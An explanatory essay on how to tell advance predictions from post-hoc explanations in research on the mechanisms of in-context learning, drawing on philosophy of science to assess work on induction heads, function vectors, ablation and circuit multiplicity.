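# Advance prediction and post-hoc explanation in research on how in-context learning works

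## In-context learning and the accounts of how it works

In-context learning is a language model's use of earlier material in its prompt to do better later in the same prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Since 2020 researchers have proposed several accounts of how in-context learning works inside a model. To support an account, they can predict an outcome and then run an experiment that might contradict it, or they can run the experiment first and build the account around what they find. A finished paper does not always make clear which they did.

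The ability got its name from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. One of their illustrations, which *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces, is a translation prompt that opens with the instruction "Translate English to French:", gives worked pairs such as "sea otter => loutre de mer" and "peppermint => menthe poivrée", and stops after "cheese =>". A capable model continues with "fromage". Brown and colleagues called this few-shot prompting and typically used 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Since the weights were the same throughout, the gain must come from how the model processes the prompt. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from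 the examples or recognises one from its training.

### Two measures

One of the two ways researchers measure in-context learning is few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers a model gives after a prompt with a handful of worked examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), for example, uses prompts with ten input-output pairs and one new input, and averages the accuracy over 19 tasks.

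The other measure does not require a task. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt named this quantity the token-loss difference and set its sign so that a larger number means more improvement. Olsson and colleagues found a value of roughly 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) in their trained models, so the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token is about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

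Token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy do not always change together, so explaining one is not enough to explain the other. Olsson and colleagues found nearly the same token-loss difference in a tiny two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters, whereas Brown and colleagues found that few-shot accuracy rises steeply with model size. The token-loss difference can also grow because early predictions get worse. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared a "looped" model, which runs one block of layers twice, with an ordinary model of the same effective depth. The looped model improved more between early and late tokens, but its loss at the end of the text was higher than the ordinary model's.

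### Attention heads and the residual stream

These models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. This vector starts as a code for the token, and each layer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote.

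An attention head is the component that moves information from one token's stream to another's. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position receives. The head then takes a weighted sum of other vectors, called values, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while separate weights determine what information moves. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, along with a multilayer perceptron, a block that works on each position separately. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model often used in this research, has 28 layers of 16 heads, or 448 heads in all.

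All these outputs are added together, so a researcher can experiment on a single part by taking one head's contribution out of the sum or putting in a contribution recorded on another prompt.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, if a text runs "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head raises the probability of "sat".

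An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. An attention head sets its weights by comparing the contents of two positions, and the position of "sat" at first has no record that "cat" came before it. A previous-token head supplies that record by copying information about the preceding token into every position. When the model reaches the second "cat", the induction head's query matches positions whose preceding token was "cat". The head therefore puts its weight on the position of "sat" and copies "sat" forward as the likely next token. Elhage and colleagues describe the keys as shifted one token back. Because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence, standard transformers with a single layer do not form induction heads.

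Because the rule does not depend on what A and B are, researchers can detect such heads using random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt feed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head's induction score is the average share of attention it gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came after the same token in the first copy. Knowledge of language does not help with random tokens, so a high score points to the induction pattern itself.

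Literal copying would explain only a small part of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads also match tokens that are merely similar, and that they carry out most in-context learning in large models. They found a head in their 13-billion-parameter model that passes the random-token test and also lines up English text with its French and German translations. Their main evidence comes from observing and altering training. They rated it as strong for small models without perceptron blocks and mostly correlational for large ones.

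### Function vectors

Some few-shot tasks have answers that appear nowhere in the prompt. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives the example "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", where the correct continuation is "bad". The model cannot produce this answer by copying an earlier token, so it needs some internal representation of the task, "give the opposite", that it can apply to a new word.

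Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for that trace in the outputs of attention heads. They ran many antonym prompts through a model and recorded each head's average output at the last token. Next, they shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. If the probability of the right answer rose, that head was carrying information about the task. They repeated this for every head over many tasks and, in GPT-J, kept the ten heads with the largest average effect. The sum of those heads' average outputs on antonym prompts is the antonym function vector.

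Todd and colleagues tested the vector by adding it to the residual stream of prompts with no examples. They gave GPT-J sentences of the form 'The word "x", means' and counted how often the right antonym appeared within five tokens. Among words that GPT-J could already handle when given ten examples, adding the vector raised the share from 1.5% to 55.2%. Adding this kind of vector at a late layer has little effect, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow and does not itself contain the answer.

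Heads that contribute to such vectors are called function-vector heads. Researchers give heads this name based on a test score, and it can mislead readers about what each head does. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads by their sensitivity to the answers in the examples and found that some of them push the model away from the correct answer.

### The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts

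On the Bayesian account, the prompt is evidence about which task is meant. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a prompt that gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Each example is more likely under the concept "name, then nationality" than under other concepts, so the probability of that concept rises. The prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by their probability given the prompt: p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

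Bayesian accounts describe what the model computes more than which parts compute it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) summarises the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves and its ideal solution, the processes and representations that approximate that solution, and their physical realisation. Bayesian accounts sit mainly at the first level. For example, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) predicts how models behave throughout training without access to their weights. A theory of this kind contains no claims about particular attention heads that an experiment could refute. The boundary between levels is not strict, however. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bayesian account to internal activations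 by treating a vector added to the residual stream as a change in the model's prior belief.

According to the gradient-descent account, the forward pass, the single run of computation from prompt to prediction, works like a step of training on the examples in the prompt. Take a linear model y = Wx that starts at W = 0. One step of gradient descent on its squared error over N examples gives, for a new input x, the prediction (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x), where η is the step size. This is a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one, and attention also computes weighted sums over tokens. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) wrote down weights that make a single simplified attention layer perform exactly this step, and found that training small models on linear regression produces matching weights.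 They left out the softmax, which normalises attention weights in standard transformers, and expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

Some of these accounts can be true together. A model could weigh evidence about the task in a roughly Bayesian way and use function-vector heads to do it, and von Oswald and colleagues suggest that an induction head may itself be a special case of gradient descent. So an experiment that counts against one account may not count against another.

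### Ablation and the order of prediction and result

A mechanistic account is an explanation of which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour and how. Researchers can test one directly by disabling those parts and checking whether the behaviour suffers, a method called ablation. Olsson and colleagues set an attention head's contribution to the residual stream to zero, and compared the method to knocking out a gene to learn its function. Yin and Steinhardt mostly replaced a head's output with its average over many prompts, because setting it to zero can put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use.

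A drop in performance after ablation means that the model was relying on the ablated part, at least under those conditions. The drop alone does not show what the part was doing. Removing almost anything does some damage, so careful studies also remove heads at random for comparison. The experimenter must choose which heads to remove and how many, what to replace them with, and what to measure. The choice of measure alone can reverse a conclusion. In the three-billion-parameter models of Kapl and colleagues, removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot performance than removing induction heads, but less harm to the token-loss difference.

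Imagine two teams working on the same model. The first believes that the seventh head in layer 12 carries out the antonym task. Before testing this, it writes down a prediction that removing the head will cut few-shot accuracy on antonyms by at least 20 percentage points and change accuracy on capitalisation by no more than three. Then it removes the head and measures both. The second team has no particular head in mind, so it removes all 448 heads, one at a time, and finds nine whose removal hurts accuracy on antonyms. It then sees that most of the nine attend mostly to the answers in the examples, and writes a paper arguing that the model does the antonym task using heads that attend to those answers.

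The seventh head in layer 12 may well be among the nine, and both papers may print the same graph with the same caption. The first team made an advance prediction, an outcome stated before anyone ran the experiment that could contradict it. The second gave a post-hoc explanation, an account built after the results were known. Readers of the research on in-context learning need a way to tell which of the two a given paper contains.

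## Why it matters whether the result was known first

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a team that predicts a result has better evidence than a team that finds the same result and then explains it. They say that a theory predicts a result if nobody designed it to fit that result, and accommodates the result if somebody did. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, introduce the problem with three scientists. The first derives a result from her theory, runs the experiment and is right. The second gathers the evidence first and alters her theory to match it. The third does the same as the second but presents the result as a prediction. Most readers will feel that the third scientist has misled them about the strength of her evidence. She has lied about when she settled on her theory in any case, but she has misled them about the strength of her evidence only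 if accommodated evidence is weaker than predicted evidence.

### Old evidence and Mercury's orbit

John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes held that it makes no difference whether a result was known before the theory that explains it, while Leibniz, William Whewell and Pierre Duhem gave extra weight to successful predictions. Karl Popper also preferred prediction, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, he denied that any success could make a theory even probable.

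The argument for Mill and Keynes's view is that support depends on how the theory relates to the evidence. If a theory implies a certain measurement, it does so whether someone took the measurement last year or will take it tomorrow. The philosopher Colin Howson argues that it does not even matter whether the theorist used the evidence to build the theory.

Mercury's orbit is the standard example of old evidence that counted strongly for a theory. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts with each orbit, slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity implies. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy for decades when Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and the new theory gave the right figure. A rule that counts only new results would give general relativity no credit for this. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, sees no justification for such a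 rule, since the order in which people learn things may be a historical accident.

The example is also a problem for the simplest version of Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence e supports a theory T if it raises T's probability. Once a scientist is certain of e, its probability is 1, so p(T | e) = p(T) and e cannot support T. Howson and Peter Urbach reply that the scientist should ask what she would have believed if she had not known e. Worrall finds it extremely hard to make sense of that question.

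Worrall asks instead whether the theorist used the evidence to build the theory. Einstein apparently did not use Mercury's orbit to construct general relativity, so by this criterion the theory predicted the orbit, even though the data were old. Dellsén's *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (2025) uses the same criterion and rejects the extreme view that only predictions support a theory. Suppose a theory has predicted a hundred observations, and its author then amends it to fit one more while still fitting the rest. The extreme view implies that the amended theory has no support, because the author designed it to fit all 101 observations, while the less adequate original keeps its support. Many philosophers now hold a weaker view, that successful prediction is usually a sign of some other merit in the theory.

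Dates are still useful to someone reading a published paper, because it is hard to find out what influenced a theorist and much easier to find out whether the data existed yet. Douglas and Magnus point out that if a prediction was made before the experiment, the theorist cannot have used the result.

### What fitted evidence can support

Scientists often need data to complete a theory, and Worrall does not object to this. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. To find it, a physicist can shine the light through two slits a distance d apart onto a screen at distance D, and measure the distance X from the central bright band to the next one. The theory then gives the wavelength as λ = dX/√(X² + D²). This establishes the wavelength for someone who already accepts the wave theory, but the measurement gives a doubter no reason to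 accept the theory, because a different X would have led to a different wavelength.

Worrall compares this with the naturalist Philip Gosse's suggestion that God created the rocks with the fossils already in them. The fossils are an excellent reason to prefer Gosse's version of creationism to others, but no reason to be a creationist.

The wave theory is better supported because it has other evidence in its favour. Once the wavelength is fixed, it implies exact results for a separate single-slit experiment, with nothing left to adjust. The discovery of Neptune is a similar case. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unknown planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Those irregularities supported only their model of the solar system with the extra planet added, but the discovery of the planet supported Newton's theory as a whole.

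Even a well-known result can support a general theory if the result follows from the theory without special adjustments. Astronomers knew for centuries before Copernicus that Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system needed an extra circle of a suitable size to reproduce this motion. In Copernicus's system, the motion follows almost directly because the Earth regularly overtakes Mars as both planets circle the Sun.

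The imaginary team that removed all 448 of its model's heads, one at a time, is in much the same position as the physicist with the sodium lamp. If a few heads do most of the antonym task, the scan is good evidence about which heads they are. It is much weaker evidence that models generally solve such tasks with heads that attend to the answers in the examples, because the team came up with that claim after seeing the pattern in the nine heads it had found. To test the general claim, the team could use it to predict the result of an experiment on a different task, then run the experiment.

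### Overfitting and severe tests

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the weakness of accommodation to overfitting, or fitting the accidents of one set of data along with the pattern behind it. A curve with enough adjustable coefficients can pass through almost every point on a graph, but it then fits the measurement errors too and predicts new points badly. A theory that predicts new data well has probably avoided overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober tentatively conclude that accommodation is a bad method only when it lacks a safeguard against overfitting. In one example, Marsha lays a tape measure along her desk, reads off 150 centimetres, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She formed her hypothesis after seeing the data, but asking her to predict the width first would be pointless.

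A formula can act as the safeguard when a model has a definite number of adjustable parameters. Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data closely and penalises it for each parameter. They argue that once a model meets this standard, whether it predicted the data makes no further difference. Douglas and Magnus object that the criterion rests on assumptions that it can't be used to test, and that nobody has a comparable measure for explanatory theories.

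Their objection seems to apply to most mechanistic accounts. The claim that nine heads do the antonym task depends on which prompts were chosen, how large an effect must be to count, and the decision to describe heads by what they attend to. There is no agreed way to count these choices as parameters, so testing the account on new data is the most practical safeguard.

Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, argues that the important question is how demanding the test was. On her view, data are good evidence for a hypothesis if they fit it and such a good fit would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false. She calls a test that meets this standard severe. One of her examples is a dent in her 1976 Camaro. A search near the scene turned up a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and the police had its driver back it into the Camaro. The fin fitted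 perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. The hypothesis about who was responsible came from the same evidence that supported it, but the test was still severe because an innocent driver's car would hardly have matched so well.

A prediction made in advance can still be tested very weakly. Suppose a team predicts that removing 50 particular heads from GPT-J will lower its few-shot accuracy. Removing almost any 50 heads might do that, so a drop would be poor evidence about what these 50 do.

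Douglas and Magnus reply to Mayo that judging a test's severity means accounting for every source of error, which is often impossible outside a controlled experiment. Ablation is a controlled experiment, but readers still need to know how many versions the researchers tried. Mayo notes that someone who searches through 20 factors will find one that appears significant by chance more than half the time.

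### How a choice of analyses weakens a result

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an account has a probability of 0.2 of being true before anyone tests it. Researchers fix a single test with 80% power, meaning that a true account passes it 80% of the time, and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that a false account passes it 5% of the time. If the account passes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is true:

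(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80

Now suppose that the researchers can run 20 independent analyses with these same error rates and report any one that passes. A false account fails all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so it passes at least one of them 64% of the time. A true account is almost certain to pass at least one. The probability that the account is true, given a reported pass, is now 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.64), or about 0.28. Most of the damage comes from the first few extra analyses:

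| Analyses to choose from | True account passes at least one | False account passes at least one | Probability of truth after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 96% | 10% | 0.71 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 23% | 0.52 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% | 0.38 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 64% | 0.28 |

This calculation does not include dates. A team with year-old data and one reasonable way to analyse them would still reach 0.80. A team that made its prediction in advance, but so loosely that any of 20 results would count as a success, would reach 0.28. Timing is often a proxy for analytic freedom, the number of defensible choices open to a researcher after seeing the results, because someone who fixes the analysis before the data exist cannot pick the one that worked.

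The damage also depends on the team leaving out its failures. If the team published all 20 results, a true account would typically show about 16 passes and a false account about 1, so readers could easily tell them apart.

Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, named one way of hiding this freedom. HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as though one had held it all along. In the example above, it makes a probability of 0.28 look like one of 0.80. An author who openly labels an explanation as post hoc does not mislead readers in this way. Rubin (2017), in *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, also uses the term for leaving out a hypothesis that the results did not support.

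Kerr cited survey data suggesting that some forms of HARKing are common and that researchers widely disapprove of them. How much harm they do is less clear. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2022) reviewed twelve possible harms Kerr had listed and found that each was misconceived, had some other cause, lacked evidence, or was claimed without considering safeguards such as peer review and open data. Dellsén points out that old data even have an advantage, because nobody can have manipulated them to suit a hypothesis that did not exist yet.

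### The amount of freedom in circuit research

The 64% figure assumes that the 20 analyses are independent. In practice, analyses of one model overlap, which usually makes a false pass less likely. If they always agreed, running 20 would carry the same risk as running one. The risk therefore depends on how often defensible analyses disagree.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this for circuits, which are sets of connected parts of a model that together produce a behaviour. The study used GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, and a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should continue a text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The prompt contains no worked examples, and the study did not measure in-context learning, so its figures may not carry over to research on induction heads or function vectors.

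Mahale varied seven choices a researcher must make, such as how to search for the circuit, how to score it and what to replace the removed parts with. Every option came from a published implementation. The study's preregistration, a dated plan made before the main run, listed 18,480 combinations of options, or specifications. One search method did not run, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold set in advance. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement. The statement classed the circuit as mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed in size.

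The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random from those 7,561, yield different statements. If N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that yield statement c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where the sum runs over all the statements. Mahale found a flip rate of 0.73. The maximum was about 0.89, because the specifications produced only nine different statements. The most common statement, from 41% of specifications, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, from 28%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. A researcher who favoured either location could therefore have found a defensible analysis to support it after the fact.

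Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate falls to 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits, so the search does find something real in the model. Agreeing on how to score circuits helps less, leaving the flip rate at 0.59. The surviving specifications are also unevenly spread across the four scoring metrics, with 52% using the same one. The flip rate measures only disagreement, and two analyses can agree and both be wrong. The result is strong evidence that circuit research can leave analysts a lot of freedom, but it comes from one small model and one task.

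### Other virtues of an explanation

An account can have merits that do not depend on prediction. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adapt a list of such merits from the philosophy of science to research on model internals. They define accuracy as the probability that an explanation gives to the data its authors fitted it to, and fruitfulness as the probability it gives to data its authors did not have. They compare the two to a model's performance on training data and on test data.

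Simplicity is also on the list, and it can be measured in several ways, such as by the number of parts in an explanation or the length of its description. Unification is the ability to connect observations that would otherwise look separate. For example, if a single matching rule explained both how a model continues repeated random tokens and how it lines up a text with its translation, it would be a better explanation than two unrelated mechanisms, even if researchers had known both facts from the start.

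Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary. By their definition, an explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity, so that no small change to it improves the balance between the two. If someone could swap several attention heads in an account for others and fit the data just as well, the account would be easy to vary, and its fit would be less impressive.

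Some philosophers, including David Harker and Robin Collins, think that prediction matters only as a sign of how well a theory explains and unifies. Douglas and Magnus answer that scientists often disagree about whether a theory unifies its subject, but can usually see whether a prediction came true. They also describe a case where successful prediction was not enough. Bode's law, a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun, correctly gave the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt, but it had no mechanism behind it and was badly wrong about Neptune.

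### Four questions to put to a claimed prediction

The value of a claimed prediction depends largely on the answers to four questions.

1. When did the authors fix the prediction? A dated public record is the best evidence. It should cover the measure and the pass mark as well as the expected direction, because a loose prediction leaves the authors free to choose among analyses later.

2. What had the authors already seen? They may have run a pilot study, or studied a very similar model. Mahale, for example, disclosed before the main run that a small trial had shown how unevenly the threshold would eliminate results. Mercury's orbit shows that old data can still count, but readers need to know whether the authors used them to build the account.

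3. Would a rival account have predicted otherwise? Newton's theory and general relativity both imply the slow drift of the equinoxes. Worrall holds that the drift supports both theories and so gives no reason to prefer one of them. In the same way, many accounts of in-context learning imply that removing an important head will reduce accuracy. The team that singled out a head in layer 12 made a more useful prediction, because it also expected almost no change on capitalisation. Someone who thought that the head helped with few-shot tasks in general would have expected a larger drop.

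4. Did the authors report all the outcomes? One pass in 20 is about what a false account would produce. Mahale drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible result, and later reported that one of the preregistered hypotheses had failed: the flip rate did differ from that of random circuits.

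## Changing the training to test an account

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, points out that removing an attention head from a trained model can show that the model relies on the head, but not that an ability developed because the head formed. To test a claim about how an ability develops, researchers have to intervene in training. They can change the architecture, hold part of the model fixed, or change which tokens the model learns from. This is expensive because they must train every version of the model from scratch. But the new models did not exist when the account was proposed, so its author cannot have fitted it to them.

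### The six arguments for induction heads

In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues published their case that induction heads might carry out most in-context learning in large models, as measured by token-loss difference. They followed 34 models through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and made six arguments:

1. Induction heads form early in training, in the same short period in which token-loss difference rises sharply.
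2. A change to the architecture that makes induction heads easier to form also changes whether and when the rise happens.
3. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduces token-loss difference.
4. Some heads in large models pass the random-token test for induction and also translate or match abstract patterns.
5. In small models, researchers can work out from the weights how the heads copy, and the same mechanism could in principle match more abstract features.
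6. Small and large models look alike on nearly all these measurements, so the mechanism is probably the same in both.

Olsson and colleagues also rated their own evidence. They separated the claim that induction heads do some in-context learning from the claim that they do most of it, and gave the strongest evidence they had for each:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with perceptron blocks | Large models |
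|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal ratings come from the ablations, which the researchers did not run on the large models. The claim that attracts the most interest, that induction heads do most in-context learning in large models, therefore has the weakest support. Some readers thought the paper claimed less. Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) that the work did not claim to explain the whole mechanism, "only that the induction heads seem to be involved".

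### The jump early in training

The first argument starts from several changes that happened at about the same time in training. The models' token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats before they had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training. (In the small models the change came somewhat earlier, between about 1 and 3 billion tokens.) Olsson and colleagues tested every head on repeated random tokens at each saved point in training and found that induction heads appeared in the same window. The training loss also had a small bump then. The one-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

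Olsson and colleagues also compared a model's predictions before and after the jump on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The model became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model now predicted it again. An induction head would make exactly this mistake. A general improvement at predicting English would explain it much less well. The evidence is only one paragraph, though, and Olsson and colleagues present it as an anecdote.

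The team knew about the jump before they had an explanation for it. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Chris Olah first noticed the bump in the loss of a two-layer model, then thought to check which tokens' losses changed most across the bump, and connected it to in-context learning. The induction head was also a recent discovery, which Elhage and colleagues had published in December 2021. The first argument is therefore a post-hoc explanation, at least for the model in which Olah saw the bump. The other models somewhat reduce the risk of overfitting, since the same pattern appeared across many sizes and in small models trained only on books. But the paper does not make clear how many of them the team had examined before settling on the explanation.

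The coincidence in time is also less precise for large models than for small ones. Olsson and colleagues saved each small model 200 times, at even intervals. They saved each large model only 14 or 15 times, and the number of training steps completed mostly doubled from one save to the next. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling, so it contains about one saved point, and almost any two changes within it would seem to happen together.

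A shared cause could also produce the pattern. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models might learn at this point to combine heads in different layers. That would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible, and the other mechanisms might cause much of the improvement. They also checked the training schedule and found no change that seemed to explain the jump. In the small models, though, the gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training ended at 1.5 billion tokens, inside the window.

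### The smeared-key experiment

To go beyond coincidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. Induction normally takes two layers, because the induction head's keys depend on a previous-token head in an earlier one. Olsson and colleagues supplied the information about the preceding token directly, by mixing each position's key with the key of the position before:

k̃ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

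Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, k̃ⱼ is the "smeared" key that replaces it, and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1. Each head has its own α, which training adjusts along with the other weights. A head with σ(α) = 1 is an ordinary head. As σ(α) approaches 0, the smeared key approaches the key at the previous position.

In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an ordinary one-layer model can match the second "cat" to the key of the first, but that key is at the position of "cat", so the head copies the wrong word. When σ(α) is near 0, a single head can do what otherwise takes two, because the key for "cat" is at the position of "sat" and the head attends there. The formula changes only the keys, not the values, so the head copies "sat".

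If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show the jump that ordinary one-layer models lack. Deeper models might show it earlier, since they no longer have to form a previous-token head first. Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are only one of several major mechanisms, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time.

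They trained smeared-key models with one and two layers, along with ordinary models of the same sizes. In-context learning did form in the one-layer smeared-key model, and it formed earlier in the two-layer smeared-key model than in the ordinary two-layer model. The main text describes the second result as covering "two-layer and larger models", but the section on model details lists smeared-key models of only one and two layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* later repeats the broader claim, describing the transition as moving earlier "in deeper models".

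### Was it an advance prediction?

Olsson and colleagues present the smeared-key result as a prediction that came true. The prediction and the result appear in the same paper, which cites no dated record of the prediction from before the experiment, so readers have to trust that the prediction came first. The prediction for one-layer models is fairly definite, because ordinary one-layer models never make the jump. The prediction for deeper models is looser, because Olsson and colleagues wrote only that the jump "might" come earlier and set no minimum for how much earlier.

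The order they describe is still plausible. They already knew that ordinary one-layer models lack the jump, and they used this fact to design the experiment. But smeared keys would be an odd thing to try unless they already suspected that these models lack the jump because they lack information about the preceding token. The hypothesis also has no part that they could have adjusted to fit the result, the way a physicist adjusts the value for the wavelength of sodium light. By Worrall's criterion, it would probably count as a prediction even without a date to show that it came first.

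It is harder to tell how many other experiments the team tried. The statement of contributions mentions "many iterations of experiments that didn't make it into the final paper", but doesn't specify whether any of these changed the architecture. The result would be much less impressive if smeared keys were one of ten modifications the team tried.

The experiment counts against the rival explanation that the jump in ordinary models happens because they learn to combine heads across layers. If that were right, the smeared-key model should not have had the jump, because it has only one layer. It had the jump anyway, so the induction pattern itself is probably enough to produce it.

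The smeared-key experiment does not rule out another account, in which induction heads only copy repeated text and other parts of the model handle tasks such as antonyms. Text contains a lot of repetition, so making copying easier would still raise the token-loss difference, and the smeared-key models would behave in the same way. Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly increased in-context learning, but that there might be more to the story in larger models.

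### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Smeared keys make an induction head easier to form, but they do not explain why the heads normally appear so suddenly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied this suddenness in two-layer transformers without perceptron blocks in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). Each prompt contained two images of written characters, each followed by a label, then a third image showing one of those two characters. The model had to give the matching label. Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels at random for every prompt, so the model could not solve the task by memorising each character's label.

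The models first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, and their accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while. Then the loss fell suddenly, induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

In a method they call clamping, Singh and colleagues set some of the model's activations to chosen values from the start of training and let everything else learn as usual. For example, they could make one head in the first layer attend perfectly to the previous token at every step. The model then doesn't have to learn that part of the circuit, so the experimenter can watch how the remaining parts develop.

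To show how such an experiment can explain a sudden change, they used a toy problem in which three vectors a, b and c have to reproduce a target product:

L = ½ Σ (aᵢ* bⱼ* cₖ* − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

The stars mark the correct values, and the sum runs over all i, j and k. While b and c are close to zero, changing a has almost no effect on the product, so the loss stays flat. Once all three have grown a little, changing any one of them affects the product more, and the loss falls quickly. If b and c have their correct values from the start, a approaches its correct value smoothly, without a plateau. By analogy, if the loss of a real model falls smoothly when everything but one part is clamped, that part probably does not consist of several pieces that depend on each other.

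They then clamped different parts of the induction circuit in turn:

| What the experimenters supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole of the first layer's work | Plateau, then a sharper drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
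| Finding the right position to copy from | Smoothly |
| The first layer's work and copying | Close to smoothly |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts have to develop together: the first layer passes information about the previous token forward, the induction head matches its query to the right key, and the head copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had focused on the matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

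This three-part account is mostly post hoc. Singh and colleagues describe choosing their clamps step by step, splitting the circuit further wherever the loss still dropped suddenly. They present the toy problem before the clamping results, as motivation, but explain in a footnote that they gave it three vectors because they "ended up finding" three parts. A reader who skipped the footnote could easily mistake the match between the toy problem and the circuit for a successful prediction.

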